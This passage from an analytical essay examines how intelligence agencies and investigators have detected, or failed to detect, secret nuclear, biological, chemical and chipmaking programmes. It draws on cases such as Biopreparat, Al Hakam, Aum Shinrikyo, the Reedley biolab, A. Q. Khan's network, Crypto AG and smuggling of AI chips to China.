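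Measured accuracy also depends on what counts as one estimate. Miller tested whether his results held for a similar American estimate from 1974 and found 89 percent of its statements correct. Schneider counts the estimates of the mid-1970s among those that overpredicted. Both can be right. Suppose an estimate covers 18 countries, two of which go on to build bombs. If it correctly predicts those two but wrongly adds two more, it is right about 16 of the 18 countries, or 89 percent, yet it has predicted twice as many new nuclear states as emerged.

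A time limit can make a poor forecast technically correct. In 1969 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability in the next five years. India exploded its first device in May 1974, five years and four months later, so the forecast was correct but would have left a minister unprepared. Later in 1969 the committee promised six months' warning of an atmospheric test, but added that India could carry out a simple demonstration at short notice and hide the preparations. Nobody in London or Washington gave warning of the 1974 explosion. The Americans' own review found that the few reports pointing to it had received little attention, and that intelligence collectors had generally assumed someone else was getting the hard evidence.

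The scores also varied by period, as Miller's results for 1957 and 1960 show. Apart from the check on 1974, his study stops before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States that signed the treaty had a stronger reason to hide weapons work, so the high scores of the 1960s may be less relevant to the problem governments face now.

### Known suspects and unknown plants

All these studies measure how well analysts judged countries they had already thought to assess. Finding a plant that nobody suspects is a different and harder task, and an agency that fails at it can still score well in these studies.

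Argentina is the clearest example of a country whose intentions were judged correctly while a secret plant was missed. In 1978 its government began building a uranium enrichment plant near Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia. Only about a dozen people in the country knew about the whole project. British assessors, who did not know the plant existed, concluded in 1979 and 1980 that Argentina had no current weapons programme. Most of the evidence now suggests that they were right, and Bollfrass's study classes their assessments as accurate about Argentina's intentions.

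Argentina's president announced the country's secret uranium enrichment plant in November 1983, five years after the project began. The plant had not yet enriched any uranium, and the Argentines probably wanted it to make fuel for naval reactors. West German intelligence had unusually good access to Argentina's nuclear industry, because West Germany had sold the country its first power reactor. Yet its assessment of July 1985, twenty months after the announcement, still did not mention the plant.

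The CIA maintained in 1985 that it had known about the plant since 1981, although its earlier assessments had not included it. A former Argentine official's account may explain the omission. He said that the American embassy's nuclear attaché asked to inspect the site after seeing satellite images, and that the Argentines camouflaged everything and arranged a false visit. If he is right, the Americans had found the plant but failed to recognise it, as they had at Dimona.

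An agency that judged fifty countries correctly but missed a secret plant in another would be right about 98 percent of them. That would be excellent for ordinary diplomacy, but the one miss might be all that mattered if the technology could do great harm from a single building.

### Programmes nobody found

The table of discoveries suffers from the selection problem too, since it leaves out whatever nobody has found.

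Suppose that governments have found twenty secret programmes. That could be 90 percent of all such programmes, with about two still unknown, or half of them, with twenty still unknown. The known cases would look much the same either way, so studying them more closely cannot show which figure is right. The table of detection lags has the same flaw, because it leaves out any programme that is still undetected, even one that has run for thirty years and would have the longest lag.

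To estimate the detection rate, a researcher needs programmes that became known independently of foreign intelligence, for example through opened archives, changes of regime or voluntary disclosures. Biologists count fish in a similar way, by marking the fish in one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next.

Imagine that archives and confessions reveal ten programmes, and that foreign agencies had recognised eight of them at the time. The estimated detection rate is 8/10, or 80 percent. If agencies have found twenty programmes in all, the estimated total is

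20 / 0.8 = 25,

which leaves five unknown. Ten cases are very few, however. With a result of eight out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent, which would put the total between 21 and 45.

Too few secret nuclear programmes are known to judge reliably how well governments detect them, but the known cases are informative. In 1993, South Africa disclosed many details of a programme that other governments had suspected since the 1970s. Iraq's defeat in 1991 exposed a huge programme whose main method other governments had missed. Romania's post-revolution government told the IAEA in 1992 that scientists under the old regime had secretly separated about a tenth of a gram of plutonium. South Korea admitted in 2004 that its scientists had used lasers to enrich a fraction of a gram of uranium in 2000. Inspectors had detected neither experiment at the time.

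In the public record, no archive or confession has revealed a finished nuclear arsenal that no foreign government had suspected. That counts against the more alarming possibility of twenty large unknown programmes. Apart from Iraq's programme, the activities that foreign governments are known to have missed were small: a few laboratory experiments and a plant in Patagonia that had not started working. A large nuclear programme is therefore probably hard to hide for good, but small-scale work may go unnoticed unless those responsible disclose it.

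This correction is also biased, because the states that opened their files are not a random sample. They had lost a war, replaced their government or decided that openness would improve relations with other countries. A secretive government that stays in power has no such reason to open its files, and they may stay closed for generations. Private companies rarely open their archives to historians, and a small firm that has closed may leave no records except some tax returns.

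## Weapons and advanced machines made behind civilian fronts

Nuclear work is especially hard to hide behind a civilian front, because governments have been suspicious of it since 1945. A vaccine institute or an animal-feed plant attracts much less suspicion, as would most businesses that might hide a new manufacturing technology. Two governments, a religious sect and a seller of fraudulent medical tests have used such fronts for non-nuclear work. China instead hid an advanced machine by keeping the project itself secret.

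### Biopreparat

Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that outwardly developed vaccines and drugs. According to *Nuclear blindness*, a history of the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, its main purpose was to hide weapons work previously done only in military establishments. It cost at least 1.5 billion roubles in its first 15 years, which was little compared with nuclear weapons research. The older military laboratories kept operating, with perhaps 15,000 workers of their own. Between them, the two had at least nine sites that could each make hundreds of tons of biological agents.

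*Vladimir Pasechnik* (Wright, 2001), an obituary of the first important defector, puts Biopreparat's staff at several thousand scientists and technicians. It took about fifteen years for one of them to talk, though people who expect large programmes to leak would have predicted a few years at most. The Soviet Union was a closed country whose scientists rarely met foreigners alone, and even Biopreparat's managers lacked clearance for the most important decisions.

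Western agencies suspected the Soviet Union of working on biological weapons, but they did not realise how large the effort was or that a pharmaceutical organisation was running much of it. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some eminent American scientists found this explanation plausible.

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 during a business trip to France. The Federation of American Scientists reports that he revealed a programme ten times as large as American or British intelligence had estimated. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected in 1992. In his memoir, *Biohazard*, he says he gave American officials their "first comprehensive picture" of the work. That may be fair, since he had helped run all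 of Biopreparat's institutes and Pasechnik had run only one.

Recognising the programme did not stop it. Britain and the United States complained privately to Moscow, and a joint team toured four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, but their Soviet hosts denied everything. Russia admitted the programme only in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

Raymond Zilinskas, a specialist in biological weapons, has pointed out that the defectors described only the ostensibly civilian part of the program. The larger military part stayed secret. The civilian front may be one reason more information leaked from the laboratories that used it than from the military ones. A drug developer had an excuse to send its director to France that a closed military laboratory would not have had for one of its officers.

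### Al Hakam

Iraq began building Al Hakam, in the desert south-west of Baghdad, in 1988 and was mass-producing anthrax bacteria there a year later, according to *Annotation for Germ Gambits*. Foreign intelligence agencies did not know about the plant, and coalition aircraft did not attack it during the 1991 war. After the war, the Iraqis told UN inspectors that it made protein for chicken feed and a bacterial insecticide for crops. The inspectors had no obvious reason to disbelieve this, according to an article for the Middle East Policy Council, because the products they saw were professionally made.

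The Iraq Survey Group (2004) concluded that Iraq had hidden its biological weapons programme from inspectors for nearly five years. Several people told the group that the Al Hakam plant had made insecticide from 1991 to 1996 to provide cover for its equipment, so a visitor would have seen staff making a real product. The United Nations (2005) reported that Iraq had considered an earlier proposal, in 1986, to attach an existing civilian animal-protein plant north of Baghdad to the weapons programme.

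A UN report quoted by the Federation of American Scientists noted that Al Hakam had design features an animal-feed plant did not need. The site was also remote and heavily guarded. But none of this was proof, and Iraq guarded many places.

The proof came from import records. In late 1994 and early 1995, the inspectors learned from foreign governments and suppliers that Iraq had bought tens of tons of the nutrient that laboratories use to grow bacteria. Iraq said the nutrient was for hospitals, which needed a few hundred kilograms a year at most. It could not account for much of the rest, and in July 1995 it admitted that it had produced biological agents. In August, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had overseen the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted putting the agents into bombs and missiles. The inspectors had the plant demolished in 1996.

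At Tarmiya, Iraq's uranium plant, inspectors could see on site that the inputs did not match the claimed product. The evidence about Al Hakam was in foreign companies' order records, and inspectors took four years to find it despite having unusually strong powers.

### Aum Shinrikyo

In 1993 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which had legal status as a religious corporation, began building a plant at its compound near Mount Fuji to make the nerve agent sarin in quantity. The sect bought chemicals through companies it controlled and passed the building off as a place of worship, using a large religious statue to hide some of the equipment. Only a few senior members knew the plant's purpose. A scholar of religion whom the sect showed around in early 1995 left convinced that the building was religious.

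Neighbours noticed the plant before the police did, complaining in July 1994 of fumes from the compound. Less than two weeks earlier, sect members had released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people, but the police there suspected a local man who had raised the alarm and kept some chemicals at home. By November police chemists had found traces of sarin by-products in soil near the compound. A national newspaper reported this on 1 January 1995. Aum replied that a local businessman had attacked it with gas, and began hiding the evidence.

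The police still held back because they were wary of appearing to persecute a religion, different regional forces were handling parts of the case, and no Japanese law prohibited making sarin. The kidnapping of a Tokyo man at the end of February gave the city's police grounds to act, and they planned raids for 22 March. On 20 March, sect members released a hastily made batch of sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands.

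The detection lag was fairly short, about a year and a half from the start of the programme to the soil samples. The police then had about four months to respond and did not use them. Senate investigators found later in 1995 that American agencies had paid the sect almost no attention before the attack, although it had bought equipment in the United States.

### Reedley and Las Vegas

In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, a California town of 26,000, noticed a garden hose sticking out of a warehouse that should have been empty. Inside she found women in laboratory coats packing goods, about 1,000 mice, and freezers holding thousands of vials, some with labels such as "HIV". According to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*, Harper alerted the FBI, which closed its investigation about two months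 later because it believed there were no weapons of mass destruction there. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) visited in May 2023 and listed at least 20 potentially infectious agents by reading the labels. It did not test any samples, even after local officials offered to pay, and the town then destroyed them under a court order.

Outsiders had seen the laboratory before Harper did. In *Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of California reported that a customer sued the company in 2022 and won a court-ordered inspection of its earlier premises in Fresno. The inspection found mice, refrigerators of pathogens stored in juice and soda containers, and hundreds of boxes of COVID-19 tests from China. The owner, Jia Bei Zhu, then moved the company to Reedley and renamed it. He had hired people who would not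 ask questions, including supermarket workers and phone salespeople, and found some of them through a publicly funded job scheme. Several later testified that they knew they were deceiving customers but feared losing their jobs.

Officials disagree about what the laboratory was for. Prosecutors say that the FBI, the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration concluded that the animals and pathogens were left over from a failed attempt to make COVID-19 tests, and posed no risk to people. The House committee found no evidence that the company made tests in Reedley, and saw little market for tests for most of the diseases named on the vials. But a failed attempt would leave supplies and no finished tests, and the company's brochures from the early 2010s offered tests for malaria and hepatitis. Local officials also reported a freezer labelled "Ebola", but they had no photograph of it, and the bags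 inside were not labelled "Ebola". The committee judged the other labelled pathogens inconsistent with a bioweapons programme. Nobody tested the vials, so the laboratory's purpose will probably remain uncertain.

In May 2026 a jury convicted Zhu of selling more than a million fraudulent tests and of lying to the government. ABC30 Fresno's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026) reports that none of the convictions concerned the biological materials. In October a judge scheduled a hearing on his request for a new trial for 16 November and his sentencing for 14 December, according to KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026).

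Officials discovered a second site while Zhu was in custody. On 31 January 2026 investigators began searching two Las Vegas houses linked to the Reedley business. SNCTC's *Chinese Biolab Investigation* (2026), a set of slides from a Nevada counter-terrorism centre, shows that someone had moved material there from California and moved some of it again in late 2023. The FBI recovered 1,266 samples. A laboratory had tested 15 of them when the slides appeared, and the only agents named in the slides are influenza A and B. *Two Illegal Biolabs Reveal Gaps in U.S. Biosecurity* (Howell, 2026) reports that officials found the site after visitors to one house fell badly ill, and that many samples had decayed too far to identify. According to the Fresno Bee's *A biolab was found in Vegas* (2026), Reedley's city manager said that anyone searching records online could have connected the house to her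 town.

Howell suggests that the two sites could have been testing grounds for Chinese biological weapons designed with AI, though she accepts that Zhu may simply be a criminal. The trial evidence fits the criminal explanation much better. But even a careless fraudster was able to keep labelled pathogens in a rented building for months after a court-ordered inspection found them. Think Global Health's *Biosecurity's Blind Spot* argues that the business probably left odd traces in several government databases, and that no agency could combine them.

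The same article describes the opposite mistake. In February 2026 a landlord in Irvine, California, reported a suspicious rental property, and the police found a home chemistry laboratory. The response grew to include FBI hazardous-evidence teams and the National Guard. The laboratory belonged to a 17-year-old college student who was doing cancer research.

### The chipmaking machine in Shenzhen

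The Chinese project aimed to build an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, not a weapon. These machines print the circuits of the most advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. The United States has pressed the Netherlands since 2018 to keep them out of China. In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a working prototype early that year. The machine filled nearly a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but had not yet made a usable chip.

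Reuters learned this from people with knowledge of the project, who described strict secrecy. Former ASML engineers worked under false names and carried matching identity cards. Huawei, the electronics company, coordinated firms and state institutes employing thousands of engineers, but kept its teams apart so that few people knew the scope of the work. Some staff slept on site during the week. The builders took parts from older ASML machines and sometimes bought through intermediaries. Reuters reported no cover story for the laboratory. It may not have needed one, since outsiders were not supposed to know the engineers were there.

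Outsiders knew about the wider effort but not how far it had got. China had announced that it wanted to make its own chips, and recruiters had been approaching ASML staff since at least 2020. A team led by a former ASML specialist filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months, and a state institute advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers. In April 2025 Dutch intelligence warned publicly that China was recruiting Western technology workers. The prototype was already running that month, when ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology.

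American and Dutch intelligence may have known about the machine before Reuters did. In the statements Reuters quoted, the American State Department and the Dutch defence ministry discussed export controls and staff screening, but neither said whether it had known.

The chief executive's forecast may prove less wrong than it looked. ASML had its first prototype in 2001, but its machines didn't produce commercially available chips until 2019. The Chinese government wants working chips by 2028, while people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. In a 2026 report on China's less advanced chipmaking tools, Reuters still described the Chinese EUV prototype as years from production. If that is right, news of the project came out before the machine was usable, though work had been under way for about six years.

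### Whether civilian cover attracts or deflects attention

| Case | What outsiders saw | Time before recognition | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat | A vaccine and drug developer | About 15 years | A defector |
| Al Hakam | An animal-feed and insecticide plant | About 7 years, four of them under inspection | Suppliers' records |
| Aum Shinrikyo | A religious compound | About 18 months | Fumes and soil samples |
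| Reedley | A warehouse that should have been empty | About 2 years from the first test sales | A customer's lawsuit, then a garden hose |
| Shenzhen | A secure laboratory | Up to 6 years, though governments may have known earlier | Insiders who spoke to reporters |

According to public accounts, none of these cases was first discovered by satellite, although some of the nuclear ones were. The buildings were too ordinary to stand out from above. The state-run projects lasted longest, possibly more because governments controlled the staff than because the cover was better.

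Some evidence suggests that a nuclear energy programme makes a nuclear weapons programme harder to hide. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that foreign governments are more likely to detect the weapons programme because the energy programme buys regularly from foreign firms, which intelligence agencies can watch or infiltrate. The agencies can also observe its known reactors, research centres and scientists, and it usually brings in inspectors. In the 1970s Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan all cited nuclear energy when they tried to import sensitive technology. In every case the United States stopped at least some of the exports or secured stricter safeguards.

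Miller concludes that a state trying to avoid notice is probably better off without an energy programme. In 1983, for example, the CIA found "no identifiable nuclear weapon program in Iraq" and thought that a weapon by the 1990s would depend on Iraq's obtaining a large foreign reactor, preferably one for power. Iraq was already taking another route. But Miller describes his support for these political restraints as preliminary, and his comparison includes only five countries that had an energy programme before they began pursuing weapons. He considers one of them, Iran, doubtful.

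Bollfrass's finding that agencies judged large programmes less accurately seems to be evidence against this. According to his Good Authority article, they were also less accurate about programmes that relied heavily on imports. American and British intelligence watched A. Q. Khan buying for Pakistan and still underestimated Pakistan's progress.

The two findings are compatible, because Miller is writing about whether agencies notice a programme and Bollfrass about whether they judge it correctly. A government needs both:

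chance of recognition = chance of noticing × chance of judging correctly once noticed.

Civilian industry can confuse analysts and still make a weapons programme easier to find. In an invented example, agencies have a 40 percent chance of noticing a programme that has no civilian industry around it and an 80 percent chance of then judging it correctly, so they recognise it 32 percent of the time. If a nuclear energy industry raises the chance of noticing to 90 percent but lowers the chance of a correct judgement to 60 percent, they recognise it 54 percent of the time. The industry would help conceal the programme only if the chance of a correct judgement fell below about 36 percent.

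Governments can detect a facility years before they work out its purpose, even when there is no civilian industry to disguise it. American intelligence detected North Korea's plutonium reactor in 1982, two years after construction began. Analysts realised in 1984 that it was well suited to producing plutonium, but only in 1989 did they become convinced that North Korea wanted weapons.

Agencies are less likely to notice an animal-feed plant than a nuclear project. If they have a 10 percent chance of noticing the plant and a 60 percent chance of then judging it correctly, they recognise it only 6 percent of the time. Nuclear energy draws attention because governments decided long ago that it was dangerous and built a system to watch it, which nobody had done for animal feed.

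A civilian cover story can also be useful after other governments stop believing it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives its members a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and Iran cited that right to defend its enrichment plants long after other governments had become suspicious. A stated civilian purpose makes sanctions or an attack harder to justify, so governments take longer to respond.

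A civilian front has to explain the builders' staff and equipment, so the most convincing cover usually comes from an industry close to the dangerous work. Biopreparat could hide among vaccine makers because they also grow microbes. A government that knew what it was looking for would also check these related industries first. For atomically precise manufacturing, the natural cover would be chipmaking or advanced materials research. Governments already watch chipmaking closely, yet the first public report of the Shenzhen machine came from insiders, months after it had started running.

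## Front companies, hidden owners and imports

The builders of the Shenzhen machine bought some of their parts through intermediaries, so the sellers did not know who the real customer was. Secret programmes that need foreign goods often do the same. A front company places the order, and several shell companies may sit behind it. Shell companies do no real business and exist to hold assets or sign contracts. Investigators want to find the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the business, even if the paperwork names someone else.

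In December 2009 Thai officials found about 35 tons of North Korean weapons on a cargo plane in Bangkok. A company in Auckland had leased the plane. Findley, Nielson and Sharman report in *Global Shell Games* that a New Zealand court convicted the company's listed director on 74 counts of giving a false address. The court soon released her because she clearly knew nothing of any other crime. The firm that had set up the company had done nothing else illegal, although it had also formed companies that laundered money for a Mexican drug cartel.

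### What a chain of companies hides, and what it leaves behind

A company may be registered in one country, have its shareholder in a second and keep its bank account in a third. An investigator has to ask each country's authorities for help, and the answer may be only the name of another company. If a chain crosses four countries and each takes six months to reply, the investigator learns the owner's name after two years. If each country gives a useful answer four times in five, all four will do so only about 41 percent of the time. The owners can abandon a company and start another within days.

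The delay matters most for a fast programme. If a government has only two years to find one, tracing a chain like this could take all of that time, even if the investigation began on the first day.

Front companies still have to pay for the goods and move them. Banks keep records of the transfers. Shippers know the delivery address and the cargo's weight, customs offices in the exporting and importing countries have declarations, and the manufacturer may have serial numbers and repair requests. A false entry in one set of records may contradict a true one in another.

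An American case shows how such records can link companies that have no common owner on paper. According to court documents described by The Wire China, a company called Fortune Global sent $1.5 million to Hao Global, a Texas business, on 15 January 2025. Two days later, Hao Global's owner paid the computer maker Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for Nvidia hardware. Fortune Global's website was registered with an email address belonging to a firm called Shengda, and one of Fortune Global's suppliers had identified the company as a Shengda subsidiary in regulatory filings. Shengda did not respond to questions, and its English website soon disappeared.

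Investigators usually need a reason to request such records, and the supplier is often the first outsider able to notice something odd. Some suppliers check much more carefully than others. Companies that sell DNA by mail order, for example, screen customers and orders unevenly.

### Buying a company without giving a name

Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested how easily a stranger could obtain an untraceable company. International standards require the firms that form and sell companies to identify their customers. According to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Global Shell Games* (2014), which carries Sharman's account, the researchers and their assistants posed as 21 fictitious customers. Some appeared to be ordinary consultants from rich countries with little corruption, while others fitted the profile of a corrupt official or someone financing terrorism.

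Researchers sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 company-formation providers in 182 countries. Of the replies, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents. If replies were independent, a customer who received ten would have about a 92 percent chance of finding at least one provider that asked for no identity documents.

Providers in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) analysed data from 1,639 firms in 176 countries and likewise found that firms in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, complied less than those in developing countries. In the original experiment, reminding providers of the rules had little effect, but they asked for certified documents much less often when offered extra money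 for secrecy.

Using such a company would be slightly harder than the percentages imply. The researchers stopped before buying anything, so some providers might have asked for documents later. A company also needs a bank account to be of much use. The emails date from 2011 and 2012, but a second round in 2020 and 2021 brought the total to more than 12,000 requests (Findley, Haberly and colleagues, 2022).

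Governments have tried to solve the problem by making companies declare their owners. In the United States, the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required companies to name their owners in a private database run by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. Sidley's *U.S. FinCEN Issues Final Rule Ending Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirement* describes the act as a measure against money laundering, terrorist financing and tax fraud.

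The United States has since abandoned most of this. In March 2025, FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) exempted companies formed in the country, so only foreign companies registered to do business there must still report. A final rule, effective 14 August 2026, made the exemption permanent (Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, 2026). According to the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), FinCEN will also delete the information Americans have already reported. Investigators can still seek customer records from a company's bank, but they must first find out which bank it uses.

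In Europe, the debate has been about who may search registers of company owners. The European Union's highest court ruled in November 2022 that public access interfered too much with owners' privacy, and several countries then ended it. A 2024 directive restored access for people with a legitimate interest, including journalists who investigate financial crime, and gave member states until July 2026 to put that provision into national law. Britain still lets anyone search its register, though for years the registrar checked very little of what companies filed.

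Someone hiding a weapons programme would probably lie when declaring who owns a company, so an ownership register would rarely reveal the owner directly. It is more useful as a record that investigators can check against bank transfers and shipping papers. A false declaration may also justify charges before anyone can prove what a factory makes.

### Khan's network and the Libyan order

A. Q. Khan took centrifuge plans from Europe in the 1970s, built up a group of suppliers for Pakistan's programme, and later used the same contacts to sell centrifuge technology. openDemocracy dates his first major sale to 1987, when Iranian officials met members of his network in a Dubai hotel room and paid about $3 million for designs. Iran had trouble building centrifuges from them, and in 1993 it agreed to a larger deal that included machines and parts, which became the basis of the enrichment programme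 at Natanz.

In the mid-1990s Libya ordered a complete enrichment plant with 10,000 centrifuges, which RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* estimates would have needed about a million parts. Khan's network also supplied uranium gas and a design for a nuclear weapon.

Khan's associates spread the work among about half a dozen main workshops, where an owner saw only one kind of part. Dawn quotes Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, describing components designed in one country and made in another, then "shipped through a third, assembled in a fourth".

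The best-known workshop was a factory near Kuala Lumpur owned by Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, which also made car parts and whose parent company served the oil industry. The Taipei Times (2004) reported that workers told journalists visiting in February 2004 they had thought the parts were for oil and gas. Managers maintained that they had not knowingly helped a weapons programme. According to a Malaysian police report reproduced by Iran Watch, SCOPE's components alone could not make up a complete centrifuge. The machinists had no reason to know what the parts were, though an engineer familiar with centrifuges might have recognised them.

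According to Frontline World, the CIA had infiltrated the factory. Urs Tinner, the Swiss engineer who oversaw production there, later said he had passed information to the agency. SCOPE's parent company, as reported in OODA Loop (2004), said SCOPE sent four consignments to Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003. American satellites followed the fourth to Dubai, where the network described it as used machinery and moved it to a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*. On 4 October 2003, authorities removed five containers from the ship at Taranto, in southern Italy.

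Even with a source in the factory, the agencies missed another container that the network had put on the ship. It held centrifuge parts from Turkey and reached Libya the following March. The Libyans reported it themselves.

Libya announced in December 2003 that it was giving up its weapons programmes. The seizure probably helped persuade it, but Libya had been talking secretly to Britain and the United States since March. It handed over centrifuge designs and plans for a bomb, some of them in plastic bags from an Islamabad dry cleaner, according to CFR's *NONPROLIFERATION*. The seizure also led to a raid in Johannesburg, where police found a system for running 1,000 centrifuges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*. In February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television. Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day, but he spent about five years under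 house arrest.

Western governments had suspected Khan for most of his career. Ruud Lubbers, a Dutch minister in the 1970s and later prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands to let Khan go in 1975 so that the CIA could follow him. If that is right, agencies had watched him for 28 years before they seized the cargo. They had partly penetrated his network by 2000, about three years before the seizure.

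The agencies had reasonable grounds to wait, since arresting one middleman in 2000 might have warned the others, and they wanted to learn about the customers and workshops. But over the next three years the network delivered uranium gas and a bomb design to Libya. The delay did not lead to a Libyan bomb because the Libyans had assembled few of their centrifuges. A faster customer might have built one while the agencies were still collecting evidence. Iran had already received enough help to continue without Khan.

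### Governments behind ordinary businesses

Intelligence agencies have used commercial cover. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 governments over the years. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company through intermediaries in Liechtenstein. They had its engineers weaken many of the machines so that American and German codebreakers could read the messages sent on them.

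The BND sold its share in 1993, and the CIA kept control until 2018. The ownership became public in February 2020, when the *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF published findings from the agencies' internal histories. The secret had lasted nearly fifty years, even though people had become suspicious. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992 and held him for nine months, but he did not know who owned the company and could tell his interrogators very little. In 1995 the *Baltimore Sun* reported that American intelligence had rigged the machines, but many governments went on buying them.

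Crypto AG sold working machines, and most of its staff could honestly deny everything. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that Switzerland's intelligence service had known about the arrangement since 1993, so an agency that could have exposed the company had a reason to stay quiet. A private group hiding a factory would rarely have that protection. The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG, which suggests that the countries with the best intelligence services were the hardest to fool.

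The CIA also used commercial cover to buy titanium. In about 1960 it needed the metal for the A-12, a forerunner of the SR-71 Blackbird meant to photograph the Soviet Union, because aluminium would have weakened in the heat of high-speed flight. Ben Rich, an engineer at the manufacturer, Lockheed, recalled in his memoir *Skunk Works* that American supplies were too small. The CIA therefore used third parties and dummy companies to buy titanium from the Soviet Union, one of the leading exporters.

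Rich's story comes from the American side, and no published Soviet record shows what the sellers knew or suspected. If it is accurate, a government that tightly controlled its trade sold a strategic metal to its main adversary because the order looked like any other. Titanium has many industrial uses, so almost any buyer could explain the purchase. Of these cases, it best supports the view that a programme can hide behind ordinary goods. However, the CIA needed only raw metal from abroad, and it built the aircraft at home, where its own government protected the secret.

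### Whether imports expose a programme

Bollfrass found that agencies judged import-heavy nuclear programmes, including Pakistan's, less accurately than others. In his article for Good Authority, he calls this result counterintuitive. Imports might be expected to make a programme easier to assess, because every order involves people outside its builders' control. Intelligence about Khan's network did, however, expose Libya's programme.

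Analysts may underestimate such programmes because they see only some of the orders. Suppose an agency detects 30 percent of a country's purchases and finds parts for 3,000 centrifuges. The country may have parts for 10,000, but the analysts do not know their detection rate and may treat what they found as most of the total. Imports also let a country skip steps its own industry could not manage, so an analyst who judges the country by its domestic factories will expect slow progress.

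Bollfrass's result does not show that imports caused the errors, because countries that import heavily also tend to have weaker industries, and some have secretive governments that would be hard to assess whatever they bought.

Purchases have still revealed secret programmes, as at Al Hakam and in North Korea, but analysts also took Iraq's purchases of aluminium tubes as evidence of a programme that did not exist.

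In the cases where purchases exposed a programme, the goods were rare or, like the bacterial nutrient for Al Hakam, bought in implausibly large quantities. Such purchases can be a good warning that something is wrong, but may reveal little about how far the work has progressed. Purchases may give no warning at all if a programme buys common goods in plausible amounts.

### Smuggled AI chips

The trade in AI chips is the best current test of whether middlemen can move controlled goods past a government that is trying to stop them. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. These chips are expensive and Nvidia designs most of them, so they should be much easier to track than titanium or machine parts.

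Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had moved AI chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing capacity. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first used alleged diversions outside China, adjusted for false claims and undiscovered cases, and gave a median of about 530,000. The second used the number of sellers inside China and the size of their deals, and gave about 700,000.

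The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggled chips has been discovered. Epoch AI allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent. If 200,000 smuggled chips had been discovered, the true total would be 250,000 at 80 percent and 2 million at 10 percent.

Epoch AI lists allegations covering about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two companies' cases account for nearly 90 percent of them. Its estimate is close to the 452,000 estimated by Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology. But both drew on an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate counts would be.

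The larger of the two cases concerns the server maker Super Micro. In the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, and that at least $510 million of them went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025. Prosecutors say the defendants showed auditors thousands of non-working replicas in August 2025, when the real servers were already in China, and later tried to deceive government inspectors the same way. Surveillance cameras recorded some of the preparations. The charges against a Super Micro co-founder and two other men became public in March 2026 and remain unproven.

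The inspectors at Dimona had also seen what their hosts prepared for them. In the chip case, a simple comparison of the purchase with the buyer would have raised doubts. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that the supposed user was a Bangkok firm and calculates that the servers would have required more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity. All of Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts.

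The other large case, Megaspeed, is harder to judge. This Singapore company with close Chinese ties imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited it in late 2025 and could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had identified substantially all the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. If Nvidia is right, the total in Epoch AI's list of documented cases falls from 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 171,000. But on 8 December 2026 American prosecutors alleged for the first time that smugglers had sent servers to China on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, according to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026). The charges do not accuse Nvidia of taking part.

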